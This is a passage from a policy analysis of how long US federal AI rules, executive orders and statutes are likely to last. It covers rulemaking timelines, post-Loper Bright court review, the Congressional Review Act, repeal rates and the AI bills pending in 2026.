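No federal statute explicitly gives an agency power over the training of AI models, so officials have relied on laws written for other purposes. They used the Defense Production Act for Biden's reporting requirement and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 for the chip rules. Pending bills would create new powers.

The agency sends a draft of an important rule to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) for review before publishing the proposal. After the comment period, the agency answers significant comments and issues a final rule, which opponents can challenge in court. The ranges below are rough figures for a contested rule, and some rules take far longer.

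| Stage | Rough duration |
|---|---|
| Drafting and White House review | 6 months to 2 years |
| Public comment | 30 to 60 days |
| Answering comments and finishing the rule | 6 to 18 months |
| Wait before the rule takes effect | 30 days, or 60 for a major rule |
| Lawsuit, including an appeal | 1 to 3 years |
| Repeal by the same steps | 1 to 3 years |

On these figures, a president who took office in January 2029 and immediately started on an AI rule would finish it in spring 2030 at the earliest. Under the hypothetical forecast with a median of January 2030, the milestone would more likely than not have arrived by then.

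An agency can act faster by issuing an interim final rule, which takes effect before the agency collects comments. Agencies normally need a good reason to do this, but the Export Control Reform Act exempts most export rules from the usual comment requirement and court review. Commerce can therefore issue an export rule quickly, and can cancel one just as quickly if it has decided what it wants instead.

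The Institute for Policy Integrity (2024) studied all 1,870 major rules issued from 1996 to 2023 and found that most never faced a lawsuit. But a rule that stopped a company from training its next model would almost certainly face one, because a few months' delay could cost the company billions of dollars.

### What replaced Chevron deference

For 40 years, courts reviewed agencies' legal powers under a test from *Chevron v. NRDC* (1984). If a statute was ambiguous, the court had to accept any reasonable reading the agency offered. A new administration could adopt a different reasonable reading and receive the same deference.

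The Supreme Court ended Chevron deference in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves the single best reading of a statute. They may give weight to the agency's view, particularly on technical questions, but only as far as it persuades them.

Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress left the decision to the agency. Goodwin and Holm (2026), in *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, list the situations the Supreme Court identified: a statute may tell the agency to define a term or fill in the details of a programme, or it may use a flexible word such as "appropriate." The court then checks only that the agency stayed within the statute's limits and acted reasonably. A general power to make rules is not enough by itself to limit the court's review in this way, as a panellist explained in Thomson Reuters' *Loper Bright Has Not Yet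 Led to an Anti-Reg Tsunami*.

Two 2024 decisions by the same federal appeals court show the difference. The court struck down a Labor Department rule on tipped workers that a trial judge had approved under Chevron. The Office of Congressional Workplace Rights' *Loper Bright in Action* (2025) uses the tipped-worker case to illustrate how the law has changed. A few weeks later, the court upheld the department's use of a minimum salary in deciding who is exempt from overtime pay, because the statute directs the department to define the exemption.

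Goodwin and Holm work for the Center for Progressive Reform, a group that supports regulation. They examined 91 lower-court decisions from the first 14 months after Loper Bright and counted a decision as a win for the agency if the court agreed with its reading of the statute.

| How the court resolved the case | Cases | Agency wins | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier precedent settled the meaning | 5 | 5 | 100% |
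| The text was clear | 19 | 4 | 21% |
| Congress had left the choice to the agency | 18 | 16 | 89% |
| The court chose the best reading itself | 49 | 27 | 55% |
| All cases | 91 | 52 | 57% |

A 2017 study found that agencies won 77% of cases under Chevron. Part of the drop to 57% may come from comparing different mixes of courts and cases. A Justice Department lawyer quoted by Thomson Reuters described win rates as fairly consistent so far. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports the department's view that appeals courts have mostly upheld agencies. *De Novo Review Is Working* (Americans for Prosperity Foundation, 2026) accepts that the win rate fell and describes the fall as the purpose of the ruling.

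The 89% figure is the most relevant to the design of an AI rule, but it overstates how much careful drafting can achieve. The same judges decide both whether a statute gives the agency discretion and how the case comes out, and a court that finds discretion is already close to upholding the rule. Goodwin and Holm point to several terms that courts could have read as giving agencies discretion but did not. Congress can reduce this risk by stating the delegation plainly. An instruction to "define covered models and set appropriate limits on their training" would be much safer than a general power to protect the national defense.

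### Why repeal needs reasons too

A court can also strike down a rule, or the repeal of one, because the agency explained it badly. In 1981 the Reagan administration dropped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seatbelts in new cars. The Supreme Court sent the decision back in 1983, ruling in *State Farm* that the regulator had not given adequate reasons.

In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Court held that an agency changing a policy must acknowledge the change and give good reasons for it, but does not have to prove that the new policy is better. The agency must explain the change more fully if it now disputes the facts behind the old policy, or if people made serious plans based on that policy.

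Suppose an agency adopted an AI rule in 2027 because tests showed that certain models could attack power grids. To repeal it in 2029, officials would have to explain why those tests no longer mattered. If they ignored the tests, someone harmed by the repeal could sue and might get the rule restored.

Loper Bright also makes some repeals harder, because an administration can no longer defend a repeal by switching to another reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. But if the statute leaves the choice to the agency, a later administration can use the same discretion to loosen the rule. Congress can narrow that discretion by making the duty mandatory. If the statute says that the agency "shall" limit certain training runs, a later administration can change the limit but cannot lawfully abolish it.

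Agencies seem to reverse themselves less than the Supreme Court assumed in Loper Bright. Vanderbilt Law School's *The Myth of Regulatory Whiplash* describes research by Lisa Schultz Bressman and Kevin Stack, who found that agencies rarely abandoned interpretations that the federal appeals court in Washington had upheld under Chevron. As with executive orders, though, the overall rate includes many rules that neither party cares much about.

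### Commissioners after Trump v. Slaughter

Congress has sometimes tried to shield agencies from elections by letting the president dismiss their commissioners only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection is unconstitutional for the Federal Trade Commission and overruled the 1935 precedent that had allowed it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably dismiss members of dozens of commissions at will. The same day, the Court upheld the protection for Federal Reserve governors, citing the Fed's distinct history.

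An AI commission that wrote binding rules and sued companies would very probably fall under Slaughter. A president who took office in January 2029 could then dismiss its members immediately instead of waiting for their terms to expire, although the Senate would normally have to confirm their replacements.

Congress could still require a quorum, or a supermajority that needs at least one vote from the minority party, before a commission acts. Either requirement would slow down both new rules and repeals. A president who dismissed the other party's commissioners might leave a commission with too few members to repeal a rule.

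### The Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets a new Congress and president cancel recent rules without a new rulemaking. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Review Act* (2024) sets out how it works.

1. The agency sends its final rule to both chambers and to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the congressional audit agency.
2. Members have 60 days, not counting long adjournments, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval.
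3. After 20 days, 30 senators can force the resolution out of committee. For 60 days of Senate session, a simple majority can then pass it without facing a filibuster.
4. The president signs or vetoes the resolution, as with any bill.
5. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no effect, and the agency cannot issue another in "substantially the same" form unless Congress authorises it.

Presidents rarely sign resolutions that repeal their own agencies' rules. Biden vetoed 11 such resolutions in 2023 and 2024, according to Ballotpedia's *Federal agency rules repealed under the Congressional Review Act*. The Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 can pass resolutions against Trump's rules, but he can veto them too.

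The act is most powerful just after a change in party control because of its lookback provision. If an agency submits a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of a session, the next Congress gets a full new period to review it. The counts below come from The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026).

| Year | President who signed | Disapprovals | What they cancelled |
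|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | George W. Bush | 1 | A Clinton workplace rule |
| 2017 | Trump | 14 | Late Obama rules (Trump's first-term total was 16) |
| 2021 | Biden | 3 | Late Trump rules |
| 2025 | Trump | 22 | 13 late Biden rules and 9 other actions |

Congress stretched the act to cancel the nine other actions in 2025. Three were waivers that let California set stricter vehicle emissions standards, and the GAO and the Senate parliamentarian had said these waivers were not rules. The other six were federal land plans that the Interior Department had never sent to Congress because it did not consider them rules. Members of Congress asked the GAO for an opinion, and the review period started when the GAO decided that the plans were rules. The oldest plan, covering a petroleum reserve in Alaska, dated from April 2022, according to *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones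 and Revesz, 2026).

In April 2026 Congress used the same method against a 2023 order that blocked mineral leasing in a Minnesota forest. The Senate passed the resolution 50–49 (LegiPlex, 2026). The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) advises agencies to send Congress even their guidance documents, so that the period for overturning them begins and expires.

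This advice matters for AI policy, much of which consists of frameworks, thresholds and letters. If the GAO decided that one of these was a rule, Congress could cancel it in 2029, however old it was. A directive to a single company, like the one Anthropic received in June 2026, would probably be safe, because the act does not cover rules addressed to a particular party.

Congress does not always overturn rules issued late in a president's term. Agencies issued more than 100 major rules without court-imposed deadlines during Biden's lookback period, and Congress disapproved only two of them. But OIRA had held back rules that it thought Congress would cancel, and the administration had rushed out its main priorities in early 2024. The Regulatory Review article calls this a success, though Richard Revesz, who co-wrote it, ran OIRA at the time and so has a stake in that judgment. The 2% rate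 is little help in forecasting the fate of a contested AI rule, because a careful White House would have avoided issuing such a rule during the lookback period.

The ban on similar rules could be the longest-lasting effect of a disapproval under the Congressional Review Act. According to the Regulatory Review article, courts have not settled how broadly the ban applies, although one federal appeals court has read it narrowly. On a broad reading, an agency that rushed out a strict AI rule in late 2028 and had it overturned could be worse off than if it had done nothing, because it might need a new statute before trying again.

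### The exposure date in 2028

Nobody can know the 2028 lookback date in advance because it depends on when Congress adjourns and how many days each chamber meets. If the House and Senate dates differ, the earlier one applies.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *How to Count* (2024) found that the cutoff date has fallen in August or September every year since 2017. Before then, it often fell in May or June in election years. Congress now holds brief sessions every few days during recesses, partly to stop presidents from making appointments without the Senate. Those sessions count as working days, so counting back 60 working days from adjournment gives a later date. A Democratic Senate would have strong reason to keep holding them while Trump is in office.

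The Congressional Review Act lookback period began on August 16 in 2024, and the Congressional Research Service estimated that it would begin on August 19 in 2025 (*August 19, 2025, Is Estimated to Be the Beginning of the Congressional Review Act "Lookback" Period*). The best estimate for 2028 is therefore mid-August, with a plausible range from late July to mid-September. The uncertainty is modest because the service's July 2024 forecast of that year's date was about two weeks too early. An agency that wanted a safe margin would publish its final rule by the end of June 2028.

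In the first months of 2029, Congress could overturn rules issued after the cut-off. If the calendar resembles that of 2025, members could introduce resolutions until about late March, and the Senate could pass them by simple majority until late May or early June. Overturning a rule would require the support of the new president and majorities in both chambers. The act also covers rules that loosen regulation, so a Democratic president and Congress could cancel a weak AI rule that Trump's agencies issued late in his term.

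### The 2024 reporting rule

On September 11, 2024, Commerce proposed a quarterly reporting rule that kept the 10^26-operation threshold from Biden's order. According to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), the rule also covered computing clusters with very fast internal connections and a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and each report would have set out a company's plans for the next six months. The comment period closed on October 11.

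Commerce started too late to finish its AI reporting rule before the Congressional Review Act's lookback period opened. Biden signed his AI order on October 30, 2023, and the period opened about nine and a half months later, but Commerce took more than ten months just to propose the rule. If it had finished the rule in December 2024, the new Congress could have disapproved it within months, and a broad reading of the "substantially the same" ban might then have blocked any later reporting rule under the same law. Commerce did not finish the rule, so the next administration had none to repeal.

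The rule's legal basis also remained untested. The Defense Production Act lets presidents collect information from businesses for national defense, which supports reporting requirements better than limits on training. After Loper Bright, a court would have decided for itself whether that power covered routine quarterly reports.

### The diffusion rule

Five days before Biden left office, Commerce published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an interim final rule. It required licenses to export advanced chips almost anywhere, on terms that varied by country, and to export the weights of the most advanced models. It did not limit training in the United States, but it would have affected where American developers could build large data centres abroad. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

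On May 13, two days before that deadline, Commerce announced that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it. But a press release cannot repeal a regulation, and GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision issued in May 2026, concluded that the diffusion rule was still legally in effect. It also found that the announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have sent to Congress.

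The formal repeal took so long mainly because the administration could not settle on a replacement. Commerce sent a draft to the White House on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it on March 13 (Chemical Facility Security News, *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule*, 2026). The draft would have required American approval for AI chip exports to anywhere in the world (Bloomberg Government, *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits*, 2026), which seems quite similar to the policy it was meant to replace.

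Commerce removed most of the diffusion rule on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The same interim rule dropped the controls on model weights, kept some of the diffusion rule's chip provisions, and added license requirements for chips going to five more countries and to data centres that serve Chinese companies remotely. The diffusion rule had been law for 22 months, but its main requirements had never bound anyone in practice.

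The law firm Pillsbury warned clients that they still faced some risk while the rule remained on the books, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export control law. A later administration could in principle have pursued companies for sales made during the pause. This risk might lead a cautious company to comply with an unenforced rule, but it is a weak restraint when competitors are ignoring the rule.

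Congress did not disapprove the diffusion rule, although Republicans controlled both chambers and cancelled 22 other actions that year. They may have avoided the act because disapproval would have barred Commerce from issuing a rule that was substantially the same, and the administration wanted to keep its power over chip exports. For the same reason, a president who disliked one AI rule but wanted to keep controlling AI would probably choose non-enforcement over disapproval.

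### Which design would last longest

A rough calculation shows how much timing and legal authority matter. Suppose the other party wins the White House and both chambers of Congress in 2028, developers sue over every AI rule, and the courts rule by the end of 2029.

Based on Goodwin and Holm's counts, with the same small-sample correction as for the Mexico City policy, a rule based on explicit discretion has an 85% chance of surviving in court, and a rule based on a general power has a 55% chance. The assumed chance that the new administration wants the rule gone is 49%, the same as the estimate for an AI executive order. If it does, it stops enforcing the rule at once, and Congress disapproves four in five of the late rules still open to disapproval under the Congressional Review Act. An ordinary repeal would still be under way.

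| Rule | On the books at the end of 2029 | Enforced at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Final by June 2028, explicit power | 85% | 43% |
| Final in autumn 2028, explicit power | 52% | 43% |
| Final by June 2028, general power | 55% | 28% |
| Final in autumn 2028, general power | 33% | 28% |

Rules last longest when they are finished early and have explicit statutory backing. But finishing early makes no difference to enforcement in 2029, because an administration that would sign a resolution disapproving a rule would also stop enforcing it. The advantage comes later, because an early rule remains law. Another president can resume enforcing it, and its opponents have to justify repealing it. That may be too late to matter for a milestone expected around 2030.

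The court figures may also be too high, since a hostile administration could stop defending the rule. Congress could make the rule harder to neglect by letting states or private parties enforce it in court. If Congress also imposed a mandatory duty, a new president could undo much less by announcement.

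## How long federal statutes last

Congress rarely repeals a major law outright, though it amends major laws more often. A president who opposes a law can also withhold its funding or decline to enforce it. A frontier AI statute passed in 2027 would therefore probably still be law at the end of 2029, but officials might no longer be applying it.

### How often Congress repeals major laws

No government publication lists repeals, so Ragusa and Birkhead compiled their own list from old newspapers and reference books. *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015) counts 89 major repeals between 1877 and 2012, or about 1.3 per two-year Congress. The political scientist David Mayhew counted 267 landmark laws passed between 1947 and 1990, or about 12 per Congress. If both rates are typical, Congress eventually repeals roughly one major law in nine. This ratio is only a rough guide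 because the two counts cover different periods and may define "major" differently.

For a later book, the same researchers sorted every bill introduced over 60 years into five types, and repeals were the least likely to pass either chamber. Ragusa explains in *Undoing Past Policies* that repeals are harder to pass because sponsors of a new law can adjust its contents until enough members support it, while a repeal can only restore the previous policy. Groups that benefit from a law also lobby to keep it. According to Ragusa, repeal is most likely in a law's first ten years, after which the chance drops sharply.

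*How Long Do Policy Changes Matter?* (2023), by an economist posting as zdgroff, summarises research on more than 800 state policies that American voters narrowly approved or rejected in referendums since 1900. A century later, just under 80% of the policies that barely passed were in place, compared with just under 40% of those that barely failed. Smaller samples of congressional legislation and foreign referendums showed a similar pattern.

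The yearly rate implied by the 80% depends on when the losses happened. If they were spread evenly over the century, the hazard rate h solves exp(−100h) = 0.8, which gives 0.0022 per year. If they all came in the first ten years, which fits Ragusa's finding better, h is ten times as large. The table applies the survival formula to both rates and to the one-in-nine ratio for major federal laws.

| Assumption | Hazard rate per year | Survives 4 years | Survives 8 years |
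|---|---|---|---|
| State policies, losses spread over 100 years | 0.002 | 99% | 98% |
| Major federal laws, all repeals in the first 10 years | 0.012 | 95% | 91% |
| State policies, all losses in the first 10 years | 0.022 | 91% | 84% |

These rates are averages across all topics, and AI is an unusually prominent one. zdgroff found that policies were less likely to last if they directly affected many people or drew heavy news coverage before the vote. Tripling the middle rate seems a reasonable adjustment for a contested AI law, which would still have an 87% chance of surviving four years.

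### What predicts repeal and amendment

Ragusa and Birkhead also fitted a survival model, the method Thrower used for executive orders. In *Understanding when and why Congress repeals laws* (2015), they report that repeals are most likely when the majority party is ideologically united and has just returned to the majority after a long time in the minority, and that each condition strengthens the effect of the other. For the Republicans who took both chambers in 1995 after decades mostly out of power, the model estimates that a one-standard-deviation rise in unity would roughly triple the chance of a repeal. For a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade, greater unity made no difference. Ragusa adds that unified control of the White House and Congress is only a weak predictor.

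One measure of a party's time out of power counts the chambers it lacked in each of the previous five Congresses, for a maximum of ten. Republicans scored nine in 1995 and four in January 2025. If they lose both chambers in 2026 and win them back in 2028, they will score six, so they would probably have a longer list of laws to undo than in 2025.

Maltzman and Shipan's *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law* (2008) found that how long a significant law lasts without amendment depends partly on whether government was divided when it passed and how far apart the House and Senate were. Diverse coalitions wrote less durable laws than strong, united ones did. Thrower found the opposite for executive orders, perhaps because a statute passed under divided government is a compromise that both sides later want to change.

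An AI statute that Trump and a Democratic Congress agree on in 2027 or 2028 would belong to the less durable group. But Maltzman and Shipan count changes that strengthen a law as well as those that weaken it, and a Democratic president with a Democratic Congress in 2029 might well want a stricter version.

Federal programmes seem to end more easily than the laws that create them. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied all 2,059 federal programmes set up between 1971 and 2003. *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*, from the University of Chicago, describes high rates of cuts, alterations and eliminations, which rose when control of Congress changed parties. Eliminations spiked in the first year of the Reagan administration.

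After the 2024 election, Ragusa expected Republicans to struggle to repeal the CHIPS Act, which subsidises chip factories, and the Inflation Reduction Act, which subsidises clean energy. They repealed neither, but in July 2025 they ended or phased out many of the clean-energy tax credits while raising the credit for chip factories. Some Republicans had voted for the CHIPS Act in 2022, but none had voted for the Inflation Reduction Act. These two cases suggest that cross-party support protects a law, which fits poorly with Maltzman and Shipan's result.

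Republicans made those changes through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass tax and spending measures by simple majority. Limits on AI training would mostly fall outside it, so opponents would need 60 Senate votes to repeal them as long as the filibuster remains.

### Four ways a law stops working

Repeal is the most visible way to end a law, and it often fails. Republicans spent seven years promising to repeal the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law. After they won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in 2016, the House passed a repeal bill, but the Senate's last attempt failed 49–51 in July 2017. *Intensity, Geography, and Time* (Mayhew and Yan, 2025) counts this as one of three major domestic repeal drives since 1900. Democrats also failed to repeal the Taft–Hartley labour law. Only the drive against Prohibition succeeded, although Prohibition was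 part of the Constitution and so the hardest of the three to remove.

The Affordable Care Act has survived, but in a smaller form than Congress passed. Scheffler (2024) calls several of its most consequential provisions "ghosts" because Congress or the courts repealed them or scaled them back, sometimes before they took effect. In December 2017 Congress cut the penalty for going without insurance to $0 but left the requirement to buy insurance in the statute. An AI law could similarly keep a duty to submit models for review but lose the fine for ignoring it.

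Congress can also amend a law so that it covers fewer companies. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed stricter supervision on banks with at least $50 billion in assets. In 2017 the House passed a bill to dismantle much of the act, but the Senate did not pass it. Seventeen senators from the Democratic caucus voted for a narrower bill, which became law in 2018 and raised the threshold to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank was below the new threshold, with about $209 billion in assets, when it failed in March 2023. Many AI proposals also use a threshold, such as 10^26 training operations, and Congress could exempt most developers by raising it.

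The executive branch can withhold a law's funding without changing its text. The 2021 infrastructure law set aside $5 billion for electric-vehicle chargers, but in February 2025 the Transportation Department suspended the state plans for spending it. CBPP's *New Data Show Trump Administration's Illegal, Targeted Withholding of Funds* notes that GAO found the withholding violated federal law. The department reopened the programme that August, after the states had lost half a year. *The Destruction of the Climate Spending State* (2026) describes a much wider campaign of paused payments under the infrastructure and Inflation Reduction acts.

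The president's powers over spending are now in dispute. According to *Appropriations Presidentialism* (Lawrence, Pasachoff and Price 2025), the second Trump administration has claimed authority to delay or cancel spending on an unprecedented scale. These claims are hard to challenge because courts often cannot review spending decisions (Bagenstos 2026). A later president could use the same methods against an AI safety agency, and Congress could underfund the agency each year.

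The effect of underfunding an AI agency would depend on how Congress wrote the release rule. If a developer may release a model unless the agency objects within 60 days, an agency without staff will never block a release. If the developer has to wait for approval, the staff shortage would delay every release, and the industry would probably demand that Congress fix the law or the president ignore it.

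A president can leave a statute unenforced without any action by Congress. In April 2024 large majorities in both chambers passed a law that would ban TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese parent company sold it. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on January 17, 2025, and the ban took effect two days later. On January 20 Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce it for 75 days. He extended the pause repeatedly, until a deal to transfer control of the American business closed in January 2026.

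Apple and Google faced penalties of up to $5,000 per user for distributing TikTok, and they kept it out of their stores for almost a month even though Trump had promised not to enforce the law. They restored it in February 2025, after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would not face liability. An AI developer might also want such a letter before training a model that a statute forbids, and a president who wanted the training to go ahead could supply one quickly.

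Courts rarely intervene in these cases. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), they have generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law, unless the statute limits the agency's choice. Congress gave the attorney general the job of enforcing the TikTok law and did not let private parties sue companies that broke it. Mayhew and Yan mention a far longer lapse, in which the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting went unenforced for generations.

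### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause sets a date on which a law, or part of it, expires unless Congress renews it. Sponsors often accept one to win over hesitant members. Opponents can then end what the clause covers by blocking renewal instead of having to pass a repeal.

In 1994 Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons for ten years. The Senate voted 52–47 in March 2004 to extend the ban, but the extension was an amendment to another bill, which then failed, and the ban expired that September.

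A spending programme can outlast its expiry date, because Congress can go on funding it after its authorisation lapses. NTU's *Reform legislation would help sunset outdated federal programs* complains that this happens frequently. Funding cannot keep a training limit in force, because once the legal duty expires, a developer can ignore it however much money the agency has.

The length of the sunset matters more for some milestones than others. A law signed in late 2027 with a two-year limit would expire in late 2029, when a hostile new president could veto the renewal. Under the invented forecast with a median of January 2030, the milestone would have about an even chance of arriving by then. A five-year limit would last until late 2032, by which time the probability of arrival would be about 75%, ignoring any delay the law itself caused.

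### Are statutes permanent and orders temporary?

Averages over all policies give little support to the usual claim that statutes last and executive orders disappear with the president who signed them. About three-quarters of non-ceremonial orders have never been revoked, and zdgroff says a study of executive orders found even lower repeal rates than his own work on referendums did. Many of those orders are routine, though.

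The claim is much better supported for contested policies. An AI order has about an even chance of being revoked after a change of party, while a contested AI statute has perhaps a 13% chance of being repealed over four years.

The gap between how long statutes and executive orders last is smaller when measured by what companies have to do. A president can stop enforcing a statute almost as quickly as an executive order, as the TikTok case shows. But an unenforced statute remains law, and a later president can enforce it again without going through Congress.

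### What a 2027 AI statute would face in 2029

Suppose Congress passes a frontier AI statute in 2027 and the other party wins the White House in 2028. Assume a 10% chance that repeal, a crippling amendment or a court ruling ends the statute before 2030, with most of that risk coming from amendment. Assume also, as in the earlier estimates for orders and agency rules, a 49% chance that the new president wants the policy gone.

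The last estimate needed is how often a hostile president would succeed in making the statute ineffective. If only federal officials can enforce it, 60% seems a fair guess, since some companies would still worry about liability. If states or private parties can also sue, 25% may be closer. For a statute that only federal officials can enforce, the calculation is 0.9 × (1 − 0.49 × 0.6), or about 64%.

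| Instrument | Still law at the end of 2029 | Still enforced at the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| AI executive order | 51% | 51% at most |
| Agency rule, final by June 2028, explicit power | 85% | 43% |
| Statute, federal enforcement only | 90% | 64% |
| Statute, states or private parties can sue | 90% | 79% |

The 49% may be too high for a statute that Democrats had passed and Trump had signed, because both parties would share the credit for it. On the other hand, the law would have few natural defenders. In Ragusa's account, laws survive because concentrated groups, such as companies with federal subsidies, would lose money from repeal. Limits on frontier training would instead put the costs on a handful of developers and spread the benefits across the public. Patashnik and Zelizer argue that a policy's power to reshape politics in its own favour is conditional and contested.

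Preemption could give developers a reason to oppose repeal of the statute. If the statute overrode state AI laws, repealing it would let California, New York and Illinois enforce theirs again. Developers would gain more from a president who left the statute in place but stopped enforcing it, because the state laws would stay blocked.

The table also assumes that the statute itself sets the limits. If Congress instead told an agency to set them, a law signed in December 2027 would probably not produce a final rule before early 2029. The new president's appointees would then write the first rule, and they could make it weak without repealing anything.

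## The odds of a binding federal statute in 2027 and 2028

A step-by-step estimate gives Congress roughly a 30% chance of enacting a binding law on frontier AI in 2027 or 2028. For a law with a standing release or training rule, the chance is closer to 7%. Democrats can probably pass a bill in the House alone, but they need Republican senators to end debate, and then either Trump's signature or many more Republican votes to override a veto.

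### The votes a bill needs

The Democratic caucus needs at least 51 seats to control the Senate in January 2027, because Vice President JD Vance would break a 50–50 tie for the Republicans. With 51 seats, it would need nine Republican votes to reach the 60 required to end debate on a bill, and 16 to reach the 67 required to override a veto. Each additional seat lowers both numbers by one.

The House has no filibuster, so 218 Democrats who vote together can pass any bill. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes if every member votes, so those Democrats would need 72 Republicans to join them.

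Overriding Trump's veto thus takes seven more senators and about 70 more House members than passing a bill he will sign. Abolishing the filibuster would do little for Democrats before 2029, since he could veto any bill they passed by simple majority.

Congress rarely overrides vetoes. By the end of Trump's first term, it had overridden about 7% of the vetoes that presidents had formally returned to it, and one of Trump's ten. The closest parallel to Trump's case is George W. Bush's in 2007 and 2008, after his party lost both chambers in a midterm. Bush vetoed 11 bills in those years, and Congress overrode him four times, once on water projects, once on Medicare payments and twice on a farm bill that it had to pass again because of a clerical error. But those bills spread money across members' districts, and limits on AI training would not, so Trump's own record is probably the better guide.

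### Lawmaking under divided government

David Mayhew's *Divided We Govern* (1991) is the classic argument that divided government matters less than people think. His counts average 12.8 landmark laws per Congress when one party held the White House and both chambers, and 11.7 under divided government.

Sarah Binder objected that Mayhew had counted the laws Congress passed without measuring how much legislation the country wanted. She used New York Times editorials to list the issues on each Congress's agenda, then measured the share that ended without a law. In a 1999 article, she found that divided government raised this share, though disagreement between the House and the Senate perhaps mattered more. Her later work found that deadlock had grown over the decades and at times affected three-quarters of the most prominent issues. Frontier AI is a prominent issue, so her figures suggest a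 starting estimate of about a one-in-four chance of a law.

The usual base rate for a bill becoming law is below 2%, based on the roughly 16,000 bills introduced and 274 laws enacted in 2023 and 2024. That rate is nearly useless for estimating the odds of a binding AI statute, because only one AI bill has to pass, possibly inside another bill. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills across the two chambers.

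A contested measure has the best chance of passing as part of another bill. Congress has passed a defense authorization act every year for more than six decades, usually in December, and members attach unrelated proposals to it. The FRONTIER Act, one of the main AI bills, takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law that passed this way. Trump vetoed that year's defense bill over other matters, and Congress enacted it with the only override of his first term. In 2007 Democrats attached the first minimum wage increase in a decade to a war spending bill, which Bush signed.

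The same route can fail, as it did in late 2025, when Republican leaders tried to add limits on state AI laws to a defense bill and gave up.

### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026) describes it as a uniform national standard for transparency, auditing and reporting. Most of the text fits that description, but the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also includes a power to stop training.

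The bill sorts companies into three tiers.

| Tier | Who falls in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone training a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, pay for a yearly independent audit, register with the Commerce Department |
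| Very large frontier developer | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Hire a licensed outside organisation to judge whether its safety measures are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

The US Attorney General and state attorneys general who opt in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The requirements are all disclosure rules. A large developer could not lawfully build or run a frontier model without registering, but registering means filing ownership and contact details and paying a fee.

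By contrast, Section 8 would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk." The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable chance that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve a weapon, an unsupervised cyberattack or serious crime, or a model escaping control.

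The Secretary could issue a provisional order, lasting up to 45 days, before finishing any technical assessment. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making a fresh finding. Together, the orders could delay a model for 135 days before any renewal. Courts could block the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones could lead to prison.

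An order would also cover any later model trained in substantial part on the restricted model's outputs or weights, unless the order provided otherwise. If a company generates training data with its best model, an order restricting that model could also delay the next one.

This makes the July bill a stringent frontier rule, but only for emergencies. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, calls it "a visibility bill at heart" with a big stick attached. Two details make the emergency power weaker than it looks. Orders can apply only to models above 10^26 operations, and officials may raise that threshold but not lower it, so a developer that learned to build more capable models with less computing power could avoid them. Section 8 would also become the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk.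 If a directive like the one Anthropic received in June 2026 rested largely on such a risk, the bill would make it unenforceable.

### The three bills of December 2026

By early December, Congress had three stronger proposals before it, which Hashim and colleagues compare in Transformer. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the loosest of the three because it would still set no binding federal safety standards. Outside organisations would do the checking.

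Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. It too relies on outside organisations for testing.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and a discussion draft soon after. Jacobs promised civil penalties and emergency authority in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use or release, and models would have to meet government standards. Developers would also be liable for harm to third parties from unintended model behavior.

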